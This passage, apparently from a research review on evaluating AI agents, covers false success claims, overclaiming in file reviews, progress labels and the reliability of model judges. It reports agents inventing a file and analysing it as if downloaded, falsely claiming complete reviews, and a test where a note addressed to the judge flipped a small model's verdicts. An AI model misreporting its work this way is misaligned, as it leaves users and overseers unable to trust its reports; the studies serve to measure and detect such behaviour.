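| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar file lies next to it | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

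For the similar file, the table counts only agents that used its contents without mentioning the switch. In other runs, agents invented a document, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. They did this without any hint to the user in 22% of runs with no download tool and 45% of runs where the file did not exist.

GPT-5's rate of disclosing failure varied too much by obstacle for a single figure to describe it. It disclosed the problem every time the file did not exist, but failed to do so in 62.5% of the runs with a broken reading tool and 72.5% of those without a download tool.

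These percentages do not predict how often an ordinary run ends in a false claim, because few ordinary tasks are impossible. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The measure covers more than false claims of success, since an agent that answers without mentioning the obstacle counts as concealing it.

### Claims about work the agent did not do

A false success is a claim of success that doesn't match the outcome, whereas an overclaim is a claim that doesn't match the agent's own transcript. An agent that did everything it reports can still misunderstand what it found, and so report a false success without overclaiming.

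Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaims in long but feasible reviews. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

- turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief;
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs;
- auditing the security of a billing service;
- reviewing the configuration of computing infrastructure;
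- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

All the files for a task fit into every model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Agents were told to report how they had scoped the review. Twelve models each made 20 runs per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

A program recorded which files each agent had read. It used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if the agent or a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) had seen one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of unread files. It sorted incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it or falsely claimed a full review.

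| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
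| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of all runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% (54.6% of all runs) were misleading, meaning that the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. If only explicit false claims count, the share falls to 52.8% of incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6, for example, rarely claimed a full review that it had not done, but it often left the gap unmentioned.

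A review can succeed even if the agent left a file unread, so these figures do not measure the gap between claimed and actual success. Each task contained one to four planted defects, and a judge model checked whether the agent had reported them. These checks give some idea of how overclaims relate to the quality of the work.

| Type of review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read from every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
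| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. They still found more than 40% of the defects, so an evaluator cannot treat every overclaim as a failed run. The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, but because they disclosed their poor coverage, a reader would know not to rely on their reports.

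Part of this pattern may come from differences between the tasks, since the proof review had a larger share of admissions and its defects were harder to find. But the link with reading is strong. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% when it had not.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, after simpler sets of files failed to produce the behaviour reliably. The 80.4% therefore applies to demanding reviews like these, not to agent work in general. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between developers.

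### Reports before the end of a run

When an agent's final report is missing, an evaluator might hope to use its earlier progress reports instead. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested the accuracy of such reports on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state.

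Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks usually left out the stage label. Among those that supplied it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between. Most of their wrong labels named a stage the task had already passed. For the five models that were least accurate in the middle of a task, only 10% to 18% of the well-formed wrong labels at that point claimed completion too early.

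Some newer models made the opposite mistake, labeling completed tasks as still at an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 labeled progress correctly 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time after it was complete. Counting "completed" labels would miss many of their successes, so progress labels can understate success even where closing messages overstate it.

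Another problem with final reports is that only some runs reach them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let agents work through complete tasks under a system that expected a progress marker, and 22.7% of the runs stopped because the agent left the marker out. Wang and colleagues warn that the final reports come only from runs that lasted long enough to produce one, and they draw no conclusion from these reports about accuracy at different stages.

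Looking only at runs that end with a final report can mislead. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs, and 40 get stuck and stop without a final report. Of the other 60, 54 succeed and 57 end with a claim of success. Among these 60 runs, the claim rate of 95% is close to the success rate of 90%. But only 54% of the planned runs succeed, so the claim rate is 41 percentage points above the success rate the evaluator set out to measure.

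### Measurements by developers

Developers also look for misleading reports before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, covers tests of whether the model misleads users, reports flawed results uncritically or investigates lazily. Its summary mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases are related to false success, but they don't measure how often the model declares an unfinished task complete.

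Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models also include scores for false completion claims. They add that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it observed in GPT-5.6's coding work. To correct a success rate with such a score, an evaluator would need to know whether the score is a share of failed runs, of claims of success or of all runs.

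Evidence from everyday use has the same problem. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. Without the number of episodes per session, we can't tell how often a session contains a false report.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that changed the instructions but kept the task the same. Guo and colleagues removed the required answer format, such as a choice between fixed options, from tasks with a broken tool or an unsuitable file. The share of runs in which the agent did not disclose the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Explicitly telling the agents to report problems and not guess lowered the share by 33 to 48 percentage points, but each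 model still did not disclose the problem in at least a quarter of the runs.

How often agents falsely report completion also depends on their situation. In scripted tasks with nine models, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the state of the task was the same. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell from this result how much each contributed. Some agents may have taken the reassignment to mean their own part was over.

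The share of false successes may be low in telecom because the customer can check the result independently. A telecom customer in τ²-bench can operate the phone and see whether it works, whereas only the agent can change the records in airline and retail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. Telecom also differs in other ways. For example, some of its tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and the text search treats any mention of a transfer as a sign of honest failure.

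Wang and colleagues report a case that is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. In a version of telecom with no simulated customer, an agent declared its task done when the connection speed was 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps.

Checking each action seems to help little. *RUIBench* found small declines in the rate of false claims, but from only 60 runs per condition. Without checks, Claude Code falsely claimed success in 14 of 16 failed runs. It did so in 13 of 16 when the software reported failed grasps and placements, and in 15 of 20 with automatic retries. The software's checks were usually right about individual actions, but a robot can complete every grasp and still put an object in the wrong place.

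On AppWorld, the share of failures that were false successes fell as tasks got harder, from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest. The gap between claimed and actual success can still be larger on hard tasks, because agents fail at them more often. If an agent failed 40% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, false successes would add 35 points to its claimed success rate on the easy tasks and 56 on the hard ones. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, larger and more scattered sets of files led to overclaims that simpler sets did not, but this comparison was made while the tasks were being designed and was not a controlled test.

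Subtle failures may be easier to pass off as successes than obvious ones. In AppWorld, 94.5% of the failures with Spotify were false successes, compared with 65.2% with Amazon. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* suggests that a missing order is harder to overlook than a mistake in a task that mostly involves reading. Experiments by Guo and colleagues partly support this. Ten of the 11 models they tested disclosed the problem less often when a file opened normally but lacked the answer than when the reading tool returned an error. Neither comparison isolates the effect of visibility, because the tasks also differed in other ways. Even when the tool returned an error, most models often failed to disclose it.

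Better reasoning does not reliably prevent false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the highest share of false successes on τ²-bench. In the runs examined, it reasoned about why an action should have worked but did not check whether it had. A result from one model does not establish that reasoning causes the problem. Wang and colleagues compared different reasoning settings on the same scripted tasks and found that the kinds of reporting failure changed, but the failures did not disappear. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were less misleading about incomplete reviews.

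More thorough work doesn't necessarily lead to more honest reports. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the number of reviews that covered every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models.

Training may be a common cause. If the people or programs grading a model's answers see only its final report, they may reward a convincing one whether or not the model did the work, and may give a lower score to one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues also consider whether tasks were so easy to finish during training that models nearly always did what they reported, so nothing taught them to report honestly when the work became laborious. They tested neither explanation.

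According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model trained to admit failure on impossible tasks will report honestly on long reviews. The training may still have had an effect, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison.

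## Using a model to judge success from the transcript

When the airline agent falsely reports a refund, a judge that reads the transcript can often find evidence against the claim, such as a missing call to the refund tool or an error returned by the tool. In the running example, an evaluator who relies on the judge reports a success rate of 62%, only two percentage points above the true rate.

### Why evaluators use judges

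A judge works quickly and doesn't require a separate program for each task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, one call to a judge took about four seconds. At that speed, judging the 900 airline runs with an outcome would take about an hour. Experts would need 165 hours if they spent 11 minutes on each run, as in the review by Vaghasiya and colleagues.

Judges can also accept correct work that a rigid checker rejects. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails, because the checker accepts only the park's name. Across five benchmarks for web agents, such checkers recognised 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, while a judge built on GPT-4o recognised 83.1%.

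A judge can compare the agent's statements with what its tools returned. This can reveal problems that the final state of a database may not show, such as a misquoted price or an identity check that never took place.

Some runs may be too long for a judge model to read. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer, and its longest transcripts contain hundreds of screenshots. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size. Excluding runs that are too long for the judge may remove more failures than successes, since agents that get stuck tend to produce long transcripts.

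### From transcript to verdict

A judge needs the task, any rules that apply to it, the transcript and a definition of success. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a particularly thorough procedure, which they call the Universal Verifier:

1. A model writes a rubric, or list of criteria, from the task alone. If it saw the run first, it might fit the criteria to what the agent did.
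2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions, then again with the evidence from the screenshots. If the two conflict, the screenshots take precedence over the agent's claims.
4. It looks for side effects that the user did not request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

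For the airline refund, the rubric might require that the agent cancelled the right booking and that the refund tool confirmed a payment of $245. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add requirements the user never stated. Models also write overlapping criteria, so the agent loses points several times for one early mistake.

The last step is separate because an agent can do everything right and still fail to complete the user's task. For example, an agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page gets a full rubric score, even though the purchase failed. A success rate for the service therefore has to use the final verdict, not the rubric score.

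The evaluator then compares the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did this for a judge that looked for lies, but the method also suits a judge of success. Two people labeled 60 items without seeing the judge's answers, half to help develop the judge's instructions and half only after those instructions were final. On each half, a judge had to reach a Cohen's κ of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported.

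Cohen's κ measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The airline judge is right about 774 of the 900 runs (86%). Chance agreement is 0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.40, or 52.4%, so κ is 0.71. Of the 558 runs the judge passes, 72 (13%) are failures. The judge would meet both standards, but they do not guarantee an accurate success rate.

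### Why the judge's 62% is close to the truth

The airline judge wrongly passes almost as many runs as it wrongly rejects, but the two kinds of error would cancel exactly only if the agent succeeded in two thirds of its runs.

| True success rate | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |

The judge looks accurate because this agent's success rate happens to be near 67%. If a new version of the agent raised the true rate from 60% to 90%, the judge's estimate would rise by 21 points instead of 30.

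The reported rate can't differ from the true one by more than the judge's share of wrong verdicts, which is 14 points for the airline judge. A judge that makes few mistakes is therefore safer than one whose many mistakes happen to balance. In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and a panel of three people, who decided by majority, answered the same 600 yes-or-no questions about software-analysis programs that agents had written. They disagreed on 44 questions, but the model answered yes 334 times and the panel 332 times. Even if all 44 disagreements had gone the same way, the two rates would have differed by only 7 points. The questions were about individual warnings and steps, though, not whole runs.

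Results from Rosset and colleagues show what can happen with less accurate judges. People labeled 140 runs by a small agent, Fara-7B, on one set of web tasks and 106 on another. The published error rates imply that the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs in the first set and 16% in the second. They also imply the following pass rates for the Universal Verifier and for two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, each with two underlying models.

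| Judge | First set (people: about 58%) | Second set (people: about 16%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 63% | 64% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 37% | 37% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 48% | 48% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 40% | 18% |

WebVoyager with GPT-4o gives the success rate closest to the human figure on the first set, even though it marks 45% of the failures as successes and has the lowest κ of the five judges (0.31). On the second set, it overstates the success rate by 48 points. The Universal Verifier has the highest κ on both sets, but it rejects so many successes that it understates the success rate on the first set by 18 points. The other judges give about the same success rate for both sets, although people found successes more than three times as often in the first.

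Different groups labeled the two sets and may have applied different standards. Rosset and colleagues also used the first set while developing their verifier, so the second is a fairer test of it.

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of agent. Rosset and colleagues used two judges to score the same set of GPT-5 runs on WebVoyager's tasks. The success rate was 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier.

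### Expert labels for web agents

*AgentRewardBench* tests judges on 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. The tasks range from online shopping to office software. Six experts reviewed each run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning to decide whether it had succeeded. On a subset that a second expert also labeled, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues compared 12 judges by their precision, the share of the runs they passed that had really succeeded. None reached 70%. The other measure they give is recall, another name for sensitivity. Together, the two determine how far a judge's success rate is from the true one:

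judged success rate / true success rate = recall / precision.

For the best GPT-4o judge, this ratio is 83.1/69.8, or 1.19. If experts found a success rate of 30%, the judge's estimate would be about 36%. The ratio for the benchmarks' own checkers is 0.67, which would give an estimate of 20%.

The averages hide differences between agents, as the results for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show.

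| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's success rates are closer to the experts' than the checker's are for the two strongest agents, but not for the other two. The judge's rate is 8 points higher than the experts' for GPT-4o and 19 points higher for Qwen. As a result, the judge ranks Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher.

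Many of the judge's errors came from trusting the agent's account. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A judge's ability to check the agent's words against the record therefore helps only if the judge uses it.

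Giving a judge more evidence can lower its precision. A judge built on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when it received the final screenshot, and 62.1% when it also received a text description of the page's structure.

The expert labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had called successful, and counted eight as failures. In their own study, human reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The reviewers may have noticed failures they had overlooked, but some may have deferred to the verifier.

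### Newer judges

The judges in *AgentRewardBench* used models from 2024 and early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models as judges on runs from the same benchmark. It used AUROC to measure how well each judge ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 0.918 |
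| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 0.907 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.874 |

These judges rank runs well, but their verdicts underestimate the success rate. Of the 292 runs in the test, 32% had succeeded. The judges' precision was 77% to 89%, better than that of any judge in the original study, but their recall was 35% to 65%. By the ratio above, none of their verdicts could have given a success rate above about 27%. AUROC doesn't reflect this error because it measures only the order of the scores, and the pass rate also depends on the score a run needs to pass. The runs also came from agents of early 2025, whose failures may be easier to recognise than those of current agents.

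Some evaluators choose a strict judge on purpose. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), people labeled 100 runs and passed 44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only two of the 56 failures, so the researchers made it their default judge and acknowledged that it would understate success rates. Another candidate passed ten of the 56, and its errors would have overstated the success rate on balance. A strict judge makes sense if someone will act on each pass, but an accurate success rate requires wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs to balance.

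The most encouraging result comes from *SkillForgeBench* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 used detailed rubrics to judge runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 3.5% of 941 decisions. When the agent worked without written guidance, human reviewers scored it at 28% on a strict measure of completion, and two separate runs of the judge scored it at 28% and 30%. A current judge with a specific rubric can evidently come very close to human reviewers, although this test covered only one agent and few tasks.

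### Known biases

Research has found that model judges have several biases unrelated to the quality of the work. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists preferences for whichever of two answers comes first, for longer answers, and for answers from the judge's own model family. The first applies only when a judge compares two answers, but the other two can also distort a verdict on a single run. For example, using Claude to judge a Claude agent risks giving that agent an advantage over agents built on other models.

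Some of these biases are weaker in newer models. In Subramanian's tests, swapping the order of two answers changed 29.3% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but only 2.6% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Elaborate answers still had an advantage. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11 points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

A transcript can also contain text that influences the judge directly. Subramanian took the worse of two answers and added a note addressed to the judge. This reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts by the Claude and GPT judges, but 77.3% of those by a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. Anyone who chooses a small judge to save money would need to test for this effect, especially if the agent could learn what the judge rewards.

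KC proposes a way to test judges without human labels. The evaluator takes a correct transcript and damages a copy, for example by changing a tool's argument, inventing a tool call or cutting the run off halfway. A sound judge should prefer the original. KC tests this approach on ordinary text answers with one small model, but reports no results for transcripts. The method also misses subtle failures that no one thought to create.

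### Telling false successes from real ones

Most failed runs are easy to judge when the agent admits that it could not finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* set a harder task, distinguishing false successes from real ones. From the τ²-bench runs described earlier, it selected roughly 100 false successes, 100 true successes and 100 honest failures. Five models judged them: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each worked under five conditions:

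- the full transcript;
- the transcript without the agent's last message;
- the full transcript with a checklist of five criteria;
- the tool calls and results without any of the agent's messages;
- the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

The best of the 25 combinations, Sonnet without the last message, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.640, and five combinations did worse than guessing. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's description of the task, including the expected actions, but none exceeded 0.632.

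A much simpler method, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in scored runs, did better. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. The study concludes that companies should use such classifiers, rather than judges, as their main way of monitoring for false success.

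Comparing 72% with 13% is misleading because false successes were much more common in the judge's test than in the classifier's. Half of the runs that the classifier flagged were false successes, or 5% of all runs in its test. If these made up 72% of the false successes, then about 7% of all runs were false successes. The same calculation for the judge's test gives about 45%. If 45 of 100 runs are false successes, a judge that can flag only 10 runs can catch at most 22% of them. The judge therefore caught 13% out of a possible 22%, while the classifier could have caught every false success in its test. The classifier still ranked runs better, as the AUROCs show, but not by the factor of five that the two percentages suggest.

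The classifier also had an advantage over the judges because it learned from thousands of runs that the checker had already scored. When it was trained on retail runs and tested on airline runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67, and a simpler version reached 0.70. Both are only slightly better than the best judge, which had seen no scored runs and reached 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.04. With 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simpler classifier recovered to 0.83. A company can therefore benefit from a classifier if it has such labels, but otherwise it gains little over using a judge.

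A classifier trained on the checker's labels also learns the checker's mistakes. When τ²-bench wrongly fails a successful refund, a judge that correctly recognises the refund loses points, while the classifier may have learned which kinds of runs the checker tends to reject. If half of the runs labelled as false successes were real successes, a judge that was always right would have an AUROC of only 0.75.

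The study's second comparison, on AppWorld, asked the judges whether the agent had completed the task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so an ideal judge would always answer "no" and have an AUROC of 0.5. The best judge reached 0.54, but this comparison doesn't test how well judges recognise success. The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 shows that it could predict whether a failing agent would report success, which is a different question from whether the agent succeeded.

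The judges' standing instructions also put them at a disadvantage by requiring a one-line answer with no other text, which kept models without built-in reasoning from working through the evidence first. All five judges are older than the ones that did well on web tasks, so these results do not show how well current models could do.

One finding holds up against these objections. An agent's confident wording can mislead the methods that evaluators use to check it. The researchers took failed runs in which the agent admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite only the last message as a confident claim of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. The classifier changed its verdict on 10 of 50.

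### Missed defects in a production agent

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms it. Scripted customers talked to it in English and Mandarin. A judge scored each conversation on how well the agent understood the customer, matched the brand's tone and personalised its service. The judge could also add a note about a suspected bug. An automatic quality gate then marked the conversation as passed or failed.

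People who read the transcripts found far more problems than the gate did. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it failed none of the 100 conversations, although people found 23 distinct defects in them.

These figures are weak evidence of what the judge can recognise, because the gate never used the judge's scores or notes. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. The scoring scheme had no category for such problems, so nearly all of them ended up under "brand voice".

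The judge's notes may also have been wrong. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found a defect in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). The judge noted a bug in 57% of the larger set, so if the sample resembles that set, many of the notes were false alarms. Counting them as failures would raise the estimated failure rate from zero to a figure that is probably much too high.

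Zhang and colleagues report that automatic checks were better at catching problems visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, than at catching problems that required comparing several turns. For example, a customer might mention a dairy allergy and then tell the agent to confirm an order that already contains milk. The agent's last reply can look correct unless the judge takes the contents of the cart into account. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the contents of the cart before and after each turn, but they did not test this.

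The study covers one company, and its scripts included more difficult situations than ordinary customers would create. It also counts defects rather than failed orders, so a conversation in which the agent invented a statistic counts as defective even if the customer received the right coffee.

### Flagging runs and estimating a rate

Suppose the airline wants to repair failed refunds but has time to review only 90 of its 900 runs. It reviews the 90 that the judge rated most likely to have failed and finds that 81 of them did. The airline can now help those 81 customers, but the 10% success rate in this group is not a good estimate of the agent's overall success rate, because the airline chose runs that were likely to have failed. The other 810 runs contain another 279 failures. From the review alone, the airline can conclude only that at least 81 of the 900 runs failed, so the success rate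 is at most 91%.

The share of flagged runs doesn't estimate the failure rate either. The airline flags 10% of runs because its staff can review only 90, and it would flag the same number if the agent failed twice as often.

Choosing runs to review and estimating the success rate also require different things from a judge. As with stated probabilities, a judge can rank runs well and still get the success rate wrong. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its runs, a judge that ranks every run correctly but passes only the best 30% would be ideal for choosing runs to review, but it would report half the true success rate.

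An evaluator who knows a classifier's precision and recall can estimate the rate of false successes from the share of runs it flags. In the τ²-bench test, the classifier flagged 10% of the runs with a precision of 50% and a recall of 72%, which implies that 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, were false successes. Precision and recall could both be measured because the checker had scored every run, including those the classifier did not flag. A company that reviews only flagged runs can measure precision but not recall, since it never sees the false successes that the classifier missed.

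## What an incomplete transcript can show

If a company keeps only an airline agent's closing messages, a judge can't check the agent's claim that a refund went through against the refund tool's output, but it will still give a verdict when asked. The verdict's value depends on which part of the transcript is missing and whether successes and failures look different in what remains.

### Five kinds of gap

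The table applies five kinds of partial transcript to the task of cancelling a ticket and refunding $245.

| What remains | What it can confirm | What would refute success | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final reply | What the agent told the customer | An admission that there was no refund | Whether a claimed refund exists |
| One exchange from a longer session | The result of that step | Rarely anything, since a later exchange can repair a failed step | How the session ended |
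| Messages and tool calls without tool results | That the agent requested a refund of $245 | No refund call, or only calls with the wrong amount | Whether the tool accepted the request |
| A log that breaks off | Everything before the break | A mistake that the agent could not undo | Everything after the break |
| A log that omits some actions | The logged actions and their results | A mistake that no unlogged action could have repaired | Whether the agent did a missing step elsewhere |

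An incomplete transcript can more easily show that a run failed than that it succeeded, because a run fails if it misses a single requirement. If the task was to issue a refund and the agent admits there was none, an evaluator can normally conclude that the run failed, but the agent's claim that it issued the refund is not enough to confirm success. When the task only requires a reply, such as telling a customer the baggage allowance, an evaluator can check the answer from the final reply alone.

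A missing tool call counts as evidence only if the log would have recorded the call. If the log lists every call and contains no refund call, the agent did not issue the refund. But if the agent can hand the refund to a subagent whose calls go into a different log, the missing call doesn't show whether the refund was issued.

Evidence of the final state is more useful than the agent's final message. In *RUIBench*, the last camera frames exposed most of the false claims. The final state can also be available even when the log stops early, so Terminal-Bench can grade runs that time out.

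### When success and failure look the same

If a successful run and a failed run leave identical records, a judge that sees only those records can't be more likely to pass the successful one. A better model or prompt won't help. To tell the runs apart, the judge would have to look outside the record, for example by querying a booking database.

Suppose the airline agent always closes with one of two standard sentences, one that claims success and one that does not, and the transcript keeps only that sentence. Of the 720 runs with a claim, 513 succeeded. Of the 180 without one, 27 succeeded and 153 failed. The best possible judge passes every run with a claim and fails the rest, so it judges 513 + 153 = 666 of the 900 runs correctly, or 74%. The judge in the running example, which reads full transcripts, judges 86% correctly.

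As with other self-reports, an evaluator could still estimate the overall success rate from these messages, but only with error rates from scored runs.

### A test with identical replies

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this principle on a simulated support desk. A script handles each refund request correctly: it identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then copies the run, changes one step and replays the copy, so that the tools produce real results for the altered actions. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs this way, 50 for each of six faults, and added 100 correct ones, so the label of every run is exact.

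Four of the six faults leave the final reply unchanged. A judge built on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, received only the request and the reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so these rates are not evidence that it can detect the faults.

Whether the judge flagged a run depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct escalations of expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. The two faults with the highest detection rates were the ones Mohammadi's program inserted only into runs where a refund was due.

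Some of the faulty runs still ended with the right refund or escalation, so not all of them count as failures in a success rate. But 75 runs with unchanged replies refunded the wrong amount. The judge flagged 73% of these, which was again no higher than the rate for the matching correct runs.

### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi measures what such a judge really detects with paired discrimination:

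paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged.

Three hypothetical judges examine 20 refund runs. Ten are correct, and each of these has a faulty copy in which the agent refunds the wrong amount but sends the same reply.

| Judge | Faulty copies flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the reply | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 |
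| Also reads the tool results | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Flags everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The first two judges catch the same number of faults, but only the second distinguishes faulty runs from sound ones. In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the third judge. Given the full transcripts, it caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its paired discrimination was −0.01.

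If the faulty copies are failures, paired discrimination equals sensitivity + specificity − 1 for these pairs. When it is zero, the pass rate carries no information about the true success rate, as with an agent that fills in its status field with "success" at random.

The next table gives Mohammadi's results for each fault. The second judge used the same model as the first, but it received the full transcript and instructions to check each step. It flagged none of the 100 correct runs, so its paired discrimination equals the share of faults it flagged.

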